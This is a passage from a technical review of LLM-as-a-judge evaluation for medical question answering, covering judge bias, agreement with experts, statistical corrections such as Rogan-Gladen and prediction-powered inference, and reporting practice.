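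Judges can also favour the general style of text written by language models. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six judges on German hospital documents instead of answers to questions. Experts comparing discharge summaries written by people and by a model preferred the human one 84.6% of the time. The judge gpt-oss-120b, which Pakull and colleagues selected as a well-aligned example, preferred the human one 66.3% of the time. The model that wrote the summaries was also one of the judges, but other judges favoured its text more than it did, so self-recognition is unlikely to be the main cause.

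Belmadani and colleagues found that how well judge models agreed with experts varied substantially with which model had answered their French medical questions. Among the judges, MedGemma-27B and Qwen-80B agreed with the experts most closely, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training a small judge, Phi-3.5-mini, on only 184 examples improved its agreement with the experts and made that agreement vary less between answering models. A judge tested on one model's answers therefore needs another test before it scores a different model's answers.

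Repeated runs of the same judge can also produce different verdicts. When Pakull and colleagues ran judges three times with different random seeds to look for errors in patient letters, the average disagreement between runs was 6.5% to 10.3%, depending on the judge. Adding rules to the prompt made all the judges' quality ratings less accurate, while adding worked examples improved some judges' ratings and worsened others'.

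### Choosing between two answers

De Oliveira and colleagues tested judges on MedQA and PubMedQA, but with a different task. The judge saw a question with one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the better one without a reference answer. The correct choice came from the dataset's answer key, not from experts. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 84% |
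| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained as a judge | 78% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 79% | 79% |

These percentages mostly measure whether the judge knows the answer. They are close to the scores strong models get when they answer the questions themselves, about 95% on MedQA and 82% on PubMedQA. The trained Llama model matches GPT-5 on PubMedQA but is 19 points behind on MedQA. The disputed PubMedQA labels described earlier may partly explain this, since they limit how well any judge can do.

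A judge that matches answers to a reference is given the bacterium that caused the patient's symptoms, but it has to decide whether "chlamydial urethritis" is close enough to "*Chlamydia trachomatis*". That decision never comes up when the candidates are copied options. Choosing the better of two answers also doesn't show that either is correct, so it can't produce an accuracy figure. The 97% for GPT-5 is therefore not an estimate of its sensitivity or specificity on free-text MedQA answers. The human review in *ReMedQA* of matches between free answers and options is a closer check.

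De Oliveira and colleagues also ran every comparison three times. On PubMedQA, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never changed its verdict between runs, but it disagreed with the answer key on 16% of questions. The untrained Llama model was right in some runs and wrong in others on 8% of questions.

### Do experts agree any better?

Medical experts also disagree with each other. In MedQADE, two physicians marked each of 18,000 answers, and 2,770 (15%) had no majority verdict, mostly because the two disagreed. The table compares judge models' agreement with experts to experts' agreement with each other, for studies that report both. AC1 is another measure of agreement corrected for chance. Figures are comparable only within a row.

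| Material | Statistic | Judge with experts | Expert with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers: MedQADE, best judge | kappa | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| Short answers: Polish exams | kappa | 0.649 | 0.921 |
| Documents: which summary is more complete? | AC1 | −0.06 to 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Documents: which summary did a person write? | AC1 | 0.12 to 0.81 | 0.93 |

The experts' figure of 0.921 in the Polish comparison is probably inflated, because it comes from a small set of control questions and was calculated after the researchers had removed the annotator who stood out from the rest.

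The MedQADE comparison is fairer, but only because it measures both the judge and each physician against a majority verdict. Comparing the judge's kappa of 0.694 with the average of 0.612 between pairs of physicians would make the judge look better than a doctor, but almost any competent marker agrees more with a majority verdict than with one person's, because the majority is less erratic. The physicians had one advantage, because they could decline to mark answers outside their expertise and the statistics excluded those cases. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of ratings for the easiest questions and 13.7% for the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained.

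*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests that judge models and experts have difficulty with the same kinds of task. It reports judge-expert agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extraction, but 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety, where physicians' agreement with each other was only 0.57 to 0.73. These ranges combine very different studies, so they are a rough guide at best. In some English-language studies, judge models agreed with experts more often than experts agreed with each other. Pakull and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which the judge agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

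A judge model can't be expected to agree perfectly with experts who disagree with each other. If physicians score only about 0.7 against their colleagues' majority, a judge that scores 0.69 may be about as good as a typical physician on those questions. Disagreement between experts is also a good reason to use several of them, since one person may be unusually strict.

A judge model can often agree with medical experts and still shift the score. On the Polish exams, the judge's errors raised measured accuracy by almost 7 points. It wrongly accepted 83 answers and wrongly rejected 33. McNemar's test on these counts gives a χ² of 20.7, well above the 3.84 threshold, so the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance.

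Disagreement among experts also doesn't explain judges' mistakes on cases where the experts agree. Pakull and colleagues report that, when judges rated documents on a scale, their ratings diverged most from the experts' on items where the experts were unanimous. But the measure of divergence penalises any deviation more heavily when all the experts chose the same rating, and the judges' average error was slightly smaller on those items.

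The medical-image study by Rabow and colleagues is better evidence, although its sample was small. The judge's scores differed from the clinicians' by 7 or 8 points. The two clinicians almost always agreed with each other, so disagreement between them can't explain the difference.

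## Correcting a judge score with expert-graded answers

A judge model that makes mistakes can still produce a usable accuracy figure if experts grade enough answers to measure its error rates. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and explained how to adjust it. A judge model works like a screening test for correct answers, so the same adjustment applies.

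### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Write *p* for judge accuracy, *θ* for true accuracy, and Se and Sp for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The earlier formula for a metric's average score was:

*p* = *θ* × Se + (1 − *θ*)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives:

*p* = *θ*(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

*θ* = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

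In the 1,000-answer example, the judge marked 69.5% of answers correct, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected estimate is (0.695 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.595/0.85, or 70%, which is the true accuracy. The same formula corrects the weaker model's score from 44% to its true accuracy of 40%.

The formula also works for exact match, which scored 42% with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 1. The estimate is again 70% (0.42/0.60), but its variance is much higher.

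### How precise the corrected score is

Experts can only estimate sensitivity and specificity, because they grade a limited number of answers. Suppose they grade *m*₁ correct answers and *m*₀ wrong ones, separate from the *n* answers that the judge scores. The variance of the estimate is then approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 1,000 judged answers, and 100 correct and 100 wrong graded ones, the calculation is:

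| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions are in the test | 0.695 × 0.305 / 1,000 | 0.000212 |
| Sensitivity | 0.7² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 | 0.000233 |
| Specificity | 0.3² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 | 0.000081 |
| Sum | | 0.000526 |
| Sum divided by 0.85² | | 0.000728 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.000728, or 0.027, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±5.3 points. The usual interval, which treats the judge as perfect, would be ±2.9 points, little more than half as wide as it should be. Scoring more answers with the judge could narrow the corrected interval only to ±4.1 points, because the uncertainty about the judge's error rates would remain. The same 200 graded answers would give the corrected exact-match score an interval of ±12.3 points.

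When few answers are correct, uncertainty about the judge's specificity can account for most of the variance in the corrected score. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example in which 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which a validation study made from only 32 people without HIV. A weak model's corrected score has the same problem if the expert-graded sample contains few wrong answers.

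The simple interval is also unreliable in small samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. In the example, this interval runs from 64.9% to 76.0%. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 graded answers, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's errors cancelled out.

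Questions that are related to each other need a different calculation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two peer-review comments were similar. Each paper had many comments, so the researchers resampled whole papers, much as the clinical-notes study resampled whole patients. They repeated this 10,000 times, redrawing the judge's error rates and recalculating the estimate each time.

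### How the correction fails

Correcting a judge score with error rates measured on another model or dataset can make the score less accurate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates increased that deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

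Checking whether a judge's error rates differ between models won't always reveal the problem with a shared correction. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge assessed the two models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied, and the interval excluded a tie. Fiedler's judges had no reference answer, but the same error can occur with judges that have one.

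Grading only the answers on which exact match and the judge disagree also gives the wrong error rates, even though only those answers contribute to the gap between the two scores. In the 1,000-answer example, the judge accepted all 275 of these answers, of which experts would grade 245 correct and 30 wrong. The judge's apparent sensitivity would be 100% and its apparent specificity 0%, which would make the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula zero.

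The missing information is among the 305 answers that both methods rejected, 35 of which were correct. Adding the answers that both methods accepted wouldn't help, because the judge accepted those too. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance. Its denominator, Youden's index, is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the judge's score. At an index of 0.2, an error of 1 percentage point in the score becomes 5 points in the estimate. The estimate can also fall outside 0–100%. With a specificity of 0.90, any judge score below 10% gives a negative accuracy. Edwards and colleagues treat such results as a sign that the assumed error rates don't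 fit the data.

No correction formula can help if the judge returns the same verdict every time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked the work of AI agents for faults and found none in one batch, so its score for that batch gave no information about how many faults it had missed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts grade a random sample of *m* answers from the model under test. Write *T*ᵢ for the expert's verdict on answer *i* and *J*ᵢ for the judge's, each 1 or 0. The estimate is:

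judge accuracy + (1/*m*) Σ (*T*ᵢ − *J*ᵢ)

The sum includes only the answers in the graded sample. If experts grade 200 random answers like those in the example, they should find about 7 that the judge wrongly rejected and 6 that it wrongly accepted. The average difference between the expert and judge grades is (7 − 6)/200, or 0.5 percentage points. Adding this to the judge score of 69.5% gives a corrected score of 70%.

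Because the method needs only the differences between the judge's and the experts' scores, it also works with partial credit. DrugAudit could use it with scores of 0, ½ and 1 if the experts used the same scale. With partial credit, the Rogan-Gladen estimate needs a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each true grade, and rare grades make that table hard to estimate.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

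experts' mean + *λ* × (judge's mean on the ungraded answers − judge's mean on the graded answers)

With *λ* = 0, the judge has no influence, and *λ* = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. An intermediate value, chosen from the data, should give the narrowest interval. In this example, it is about 0.7.

### Which method is more precise

The table compares the methods for the same judge and a true accuracy of 70%, with 200 randomly chosen expert-graded answers and 1,000 others that only the judge scores.

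| Method | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Experts' grades alone | ±6.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.0 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large random samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ is at least as precise as prediction-powered inference. In their simulations, PPI++ confidence intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

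Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes about which of two chatbot responses was better. They used 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per comparison, for the correction. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. Those 41 to 49 votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. The judges had a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46, far below the 0.85 in the worked example, and the choice of method matters less for a good judge.

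The Rogan-Gladen estimate can be less precise than one based on the experts' grades alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derived the conditions for this, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise, even at a true accuracy of 50%, where it helps most. The judge in the Polish exam study falls just short, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 84%. PPI++ avoids this problem in large samples because it can reduce *λ* towards 0.

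Rogan-Gladen is the better choice when the graded answers come from a set with a different share of correct answers but the judge's error rates are the same. The judge in the worked example scores a model with 90% true accuracy at 86.5%, so the average difference on that model's answers is +3.5 points. Adding this to the judge's 44% for the weaker model gives 47.5%, which is further from the true 40% than the uncorrected score, while Rogan-Gladen gives 40%. Rogan-Gladen can also be more precise if a large set of graded answers already exists, since known error rates would narrow its interval to ±3.4 points. Fiedler's results are a reason to grade some of the new model's answers before relying on existing grades.

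A set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers isn't a random sample, so it also suits only Rogan-Gladen. If 30% of answers are wrong, experts building this set from scratch must grade about 333 answers to find 100 wrong ones. Those 333 grades would estimate accuracy to ±4.9 points without the judge.

### Sampling from every cell of the verdict table

A random sample is the simplest design, but experts can also grade a different share of the answers in each of the four cells of the two-by-two table of verdicts, choosing answers at random within each cell. Each graded answer then gets a weight equal to the number of answers in its cell divided by the number graded there. The table shows a sample of 176 answers that happens to match the true proportions exactly.

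| Verdicts | Answers | Graded | Weight | Correct, wrong in sample | Correct, wrong after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 420 | 60 | 7 | 60, 0 | 420, 0 |
| Only the judge accepts | 275 | 55 | 5 | 49, 6 | 245, 30 |
| Only exact match accepts | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Both reject | 305 | 61 | 5 | 7, 54 | 35, 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 176 | | 116, 60 | 700, 300 |

The weighted totals give the correct accuracy, 70%, and the correct sensitivity and specificity for both metrics. Without the weights, accuracy would be 116/176, or 66%, and the sensitivity of exact match would be 52% instead of 60%.

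Experts should grade a sample of the answers that both methods accept, because both can be wrong. Even if all 60 answers in a sample are correct, up to about 5% of the answers that both methods accept could be wrong, which would lower overall accuracy by 2 points. If the third cell contained any answers, experts would need to grade those too, and could grade all of them if there were only a few.

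*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) combines this weighting with the judge's scores. In the example, the weighted differences between the experts and the judge are +35 and −30 answers, which raise the score from 69.5% to 70%. The estimate stays valid even if the judge is poor, because the researchers set the probability that an expert grades each answer.

Kim also shows how to divide the experts' time. In one example, the judge predicts expert ratings well for one group of 500 items and poorly for another group of 500. Grading 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second gives the same precision as grading 150 and 45. The gain over a plain random sample is much smaller, at most about 13% fewer expert grades in the cases Kim tried.

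Sampling by the judge's verdict without reweighting can test the judge on hard cases, but it doesn't estimate the judge's average performance. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) drew 15 items from each of nine models, spread across the judge's possible scores, and states that the agreement figures describe only that sample. The researchers also hid the model's name and the judge's score from the experts, a sensible precaution for any such sample.

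### How many answers to grade

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 expert-graded answers for each model or condition, with a minimum of 15. Thirty is enough to attempt a correction but not to measure accuracy well. In the worked example, 30 randomly chosen answers would give PPI++ an interval of about ±9 points, and there is a 13% chance that they would include none of the judge's errors, which would make the judge look perfect. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding one invented false acceptance and one invented false rejection to the graded set, and disclosing the addition.

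The value of each expert grade depends on *ρ*², the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts. If *m* of *N* answers are graded, PPI++ is about as precise as this number of expert grades without a judge:

*m* / [1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*)]

The judge in the worked example has a *ρ*² of 0.72, so grading 200 of the 1,000 answers gives an estimate about as precise as grading 470 without the judge. Arawjo advises aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge below about 0.2. The Polish exam judge reaches 0.43, so it could still save some expert work with PPI++, although it is too weak for Rogan-Gladen.

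Extra judge verdicts bring diminishing returns. By Kim's formula, with a *ρ*² of 0.7, 65 expert grades and 2,000 judge verdicts give the same precision as 200 expert grades alone. Even with unlimited verdicts, matching that precision would still take at least 60 expert grades.

Researchers also need to keep the graded sample separate from any answers they use to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise they may fix the judge's errors on that sample in particular, and the correction will underestimate its errors on other answers.

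Arawjo recommends correcting the score even when the judge agrees well with people. In an example, six judge models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. The uncorrected scores differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but human scores for all the essays did not (*p* = 0.47). After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the corrected test with 300 different random samples, the difference was significant in 5% of them, about what chance alone would produce.

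## Choosing a metric and reporting the result

A researcher who scores the same answers by exact match and with a judge model has to decide which score to put in the abstract. The choice depends mostly on the kind of answer the questions call for. Readers can check either score only if the paper also reports the counts behind it.

### Which figure should come first?

The strongest reasons to use exact match are that anyone can recompute the score and that an answer it accepts is very likely to be right. A hospital comparing two systems tested a year apart needs a scoring method that hasn't changed in between.

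The strongest case for a judge model is that readers want to know how often the system is right, and on free text exact match can be off by 40 percentage points or more. The error also varies between systems, so exact match can rank them wrongly even though its scores are repeatable.

Reporting both the exact-match and judge scores takes almost no extra work once the judge has run. If the gap between them jumps from 5 to 30 points between two versions of a system, the new version has probably changed how it words its answers. The true accuracy may lie outside the range between the two scores, as in the earlier 1,000-answer example, where both scores were too low.

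The time needed for grading matters less than it seems, because most of the work of using a judge model is checking it. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that evaluated a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. It also describes a fact-checking study in which three clinicians spent 1,618 hours marking 13,290 statements. If each clinician marked every statement, they took about two and a half minutes per verdict. At that rate, one expert could grade 200 answers in about 8 hours, which most research groups could manage.

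Exact match is more repeatable than a judge model. Judges can be consistent in the short run, and *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, found that judges agreed with each other more than people did. But their consistency over months is unknown. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* found that none of 49 studies had tested whether a judge's scores stay stable over time. The review recommends regularly rerunning a fixed set of cases with known results and investigating any change of more than 5%. Using a judge with downloadable weights avoids unannounced updates to the model.

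Answer length can bias both methods. Exact match penalises verbose models, while the judges in the global health study tended to rate longer answers more favourably. Reporting both scores makes a large effect of style easier to notice, but it doesn't cancel these biases. The scoping review found only one study that had tested for length bias. A simple test is to check whether the judge's scores rise with length among answers of similar quality. The review suggests a correlation below 0.2 as a pass mark, though it calls its thresholds starting points.

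False acceptances are the best argument against relying on a judge alone in medicine. In the 1,000-answer example, 30 of the 695 answers the judge accepted were wrong (4%). For the weaker model, 60 of the 440 accepted answers were wrong (14%). A developer who used the judge's verdicts to decide which questions the weaker model could answer without review would be wrong about one in seven of the questions they approved.

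Judge models catch many obvious errors. Genovese and colleagues describe a test with 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus, and five open models flagged almost all of them. On average, the same models correctly judged whether an answer left out important content only 68% of the time. Accuracy counts a wrong dose and a wrong chromosome equally, so dangerous errors need a separate count. The false-claim field in the CareQA prompt from *Medmarks* also covers unsafe medical guidance.

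### A rule for each type of answer

Exact match should be the primary metric when the answer is a fixed label, and a judge model's score should be primary when the answer is an explanation. Answers that are names need both scores.

| Type of answer | Example | How to score it | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | yes, no or maybe; an option letter | Constrain the last line and match it exactly | Exact-match accuracy, with the share of parse failures |
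| Named entity | a gene, virus or drug | Match against an alias list, then judge only the non-matches | Combined score, with the alias-list score beside it |
| Free explanation | advice to a patient; a study's conclusion | Use a judge with error rates measured on expert-graded answers | Corrected judge accuracy, with an interval |

When the answers are fixed labels, the prompt can let the model reason freely and ask it to put only the label on the last line. Some models will ignore this instruction. In early tests for *Medmarks*, even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer, and small or medically trained models broke the format more often. A strict extractor would therefore penalise some of the models that are most important to measure fairly in a medical benchmark.

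The *Medmarks* grader accepts the letter, the option's text or both, and is designed to ignore letters next to a negation, as in "not C". Its two known weaknesses are that it can reject a correct answer that appears only in the middle of a paragraph, and that it rejects a wrong letter followed by the correct text. The second is defensible because such a response contradicts itself.

A language model can read responses that the extractor still can't parse. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge about early literacy, sends only these responses to a judge model and asks whether each one indicates the correct letter. As with PubMedQA's labels, it would be safer to ask which letter the response chose without revealing the correct one. The results should still include the number of responses that needed this step.

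For named entities, the accuracy of exact-match scoring depends mostly on the alias list. On that benchmark, many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the answer list. Checking the most frequent non-matches is therefore a good way to find missing names, and it takes much less reading than BioASQ's review of submissions. An expert should approve each addition, because several models can also give the same wrong answer. Every system then needs rescoring with the new list.

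When judge models score free-text explanations, researchers have to check the judge on each criterion they report. In the global health study, judge models gave ratings equivalent to people's on fewer than half of the criteria, and all of them failed to recognise demographic bias. Combining several judges helped only slightly. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a better result for answers to patients' questions about surgery, where the judge's overall estimates came close to physicians', but it limits that conclusion to the task and setup it tested.

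Pakull and colleagues also argue that, for hospital documents, a judge model's scores are valid only if the model agrees with experts under the conditions of intended use. Without expert grades, developers can still use a judge's scores to compare draft versions of a system, but they shouldn't publish those scores as the system's accuracy.

### Match-then-judge scoring

Using a judge only for non-matches gives each answer this score:

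*M*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ + (1 − *E*ᵢ) × *J*ᵢ

An answer passes if either method accepts it. In terms of the two-by-two table, the combined accuracy is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/*n*.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses this method for general search questions. The judge receives only the misses from which the program extracted an answer. A response with no extracted answer stays at 0, so the judge can't correct extraction failures. Wu and colleagues report the combined score as their main result and put exact match and token F1 in an appendix, so readers can see how much of each score came from the judge.

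The string match's false acceptances stay in the score because only the answers it rejects go to the judge. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the string match accepts 420 of those plus 10 wrong ones, such as "15 mg" for "1.5 mg". A perfect judge would add the other 280 correct answers, making the combined score 710/1,000, or 71%, when the true accuracy is 70%.

The combined specificity can't be higher than that of the string match, however good the judge is. Careful normalisation matters more here than in ordinary exact match, because readers may assume that the judge has checked every answer.

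Checking the matches too solves this. For *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific diagrams, people reviewed a sample of verdicts from each stage. They disagreed with one of 130 from the matching rules (99.2% agreement) and four of 70 from the judge (94.3%). One error in 130 is reassuring, but the true error rate could still be about 4%.

Researchers can also audit the scoring by running the judge on every answer, without changing the combined score. This gives the count *c*, which match-then-judge scoring leaves unknown. A person can usually read all the answers in that cell.

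### What to report

A reader needs the following to check an accuracy figure or recalculate it with another metric:

- every question, reference answer and model response, stored as text
- the extraction and normalisation code, and the alias list
- the number of responses with no readable answer, and how they were scored
- the judge's name and exact version, the dates of the calls, the full prompt, and settings such as temperature
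- the number of judge replies with no readable verdict
- the four counts in the two-by-two table
- the number of expert-graded answers, how researchers chose them, who graded them and how often the experts agreed
- the sensitivity and specificity of each metric on those answers
- the corrected accuracy, with an interval
- a paired test for any claim that one system is better than another

The stored responses are the most valuable item, because they let someone rescore an old system with a better judge.

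"Agreement with experts" also needs a definition. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with most of them only 51%.

### An example with invented results

The system, the judge and all the numbers in this example are invented.

> System X answered 800 questions about genes, drugs and diseases. Its corrected accuracy was 72.0% (95% interval 67.6% to 76.4%). Alias-list match accepted 55.5% of the answers, and Judge J (version of 1 September 2026, temperature 0) accepted 74.0%. Twelve responses contained no readable answer and counted as wrong under both metrics. Two physicians graded a random sample of 200 answers without seeing either metric's verdicts. They agreed on 186 and settled the other 14 by discussion. They also graded the previous version, System W, on the same 200 questions,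 and its corrected accuracy was 66.5%. The difference of 5.5 points has a 95% interval of −0.1 to 11.1, so System X may be no better than System W.

| System X (invented data) | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses with no readable answer | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both metrics accept (*a*) | 440 |
| Only the judge accepts (*b*) | 152 |
| Only alias-list match accepts (*c*) | 4 |
| Both metrics reject (*d*) | 204 |
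| Alias-list match | 444 of 800 (55.5%) |
| Judge accuracy | 592 of 800 (74.0%) |
| Gap | 18.5 points |
| Match-then-judge score | 596 of 800 (74.5%) |
| Judge's sensitivity | 139 of 144 (97%) |
| Judge's specificity | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| Alias-list match's sensitivity | 110 of 144 (76%) |
| Alias-list match's specificity | 55 of 56 (98%) |
| Corrected accuracy | 72.0% (67.6% to 76.4%) |

The headline figure is the corrected score because the experts' grades were available. Without them, the headline figure would be the match-then-judge score of 74.5%. The judge wrongly accepted 9 of the 200 graded answers and wrongly rejected 5, so the correction lowers its score by 2 points.

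The corrected interval for the difference between System X and System W allows for the judge's errors on each system, and it just includes zero. The difference would look more convincing without the correction. If the judge accepted only System X's answer on 96 questions and only System W's on 60, McNemar's test would give a χ² of 7.9, well above the 3.84 threshold, but that test assumes the judge's verdicts are correct.

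### What studies report in practice

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies, published between January 2023 and February 2026, that used judge models in healthcare. They recorded whether each study had compared its judge with human experts, but they don't give the total. Their charts of agreement with experts include 13 studies for percent agreement, 10 for kappa and 13 for correlation, which is at most 36 of the 134 studies, or 27%. The share that compared judges with experts could be higher, since some studies may have used other statistics.

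Median agreement in those charts was 83%, and median kappa was 0.78. These figures probably overstate agreement for judges in general, because researchers who measure agreement may also design the judge more carefully. Four of the 134 studies didn't name the judge model.

In the smaller scoping review, 13 of the 49 studies (27%) used no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. Some of those 36 only had experts look over a sample of the judge's output, without comparing verdicts item by item, so fewer than 36 could have calculated an error rate. The review also found that 40% of studies didn't report their prompts, so readers can't know what their judges counted as correct.

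*Medmarks*, which covers 30 benchmarks and 61 models, is much more open. All its datasets are public, and it publishes its code, its judges' names and settings, and an example judge prompt. For most open-ended tasks it uses two judges, GPT-5 mini and either Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast.

*Medmarks* chose these judges by having people blindly compare the candidates' verdicts on the answers where the candidates disagreed most. The comparisons showed that Gemini 3 Flash was far too lenient when it gave numerical scores, so *Medmarks* used Grok for those instead. But preferences between two judges on disputed answers don't measure either judge's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct the scores for judge errors.

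The team noticed that some judge models could correct poor reference answers, which it calls both a benefit and an issue. Counting how often this happened would show how far the scores measure something other than agreement with the reference.

*Medmarks* ranks models by win rate. A model's win rate is the share of other models it beats on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks with more weight on larger ones. A lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30, so a small bias in the judge can change the ranking.

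Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the tasks with fixed scoring rules but eighth of twelve on the judge-scored tasks, while GPT-5.2 rose from fifth to first. GPT-5 mini, one of the judges, may have favoured models from its own family, but Gemini 3 Flash judged many of the same tasks and Gemini 3 Pro still ranked eighth. The two sets differ in their tasks as well as their metrics, so the change in ranking could reflect a real difference in ability. Expert grades for a few hundred of the open-ended answers would help show whether it does.
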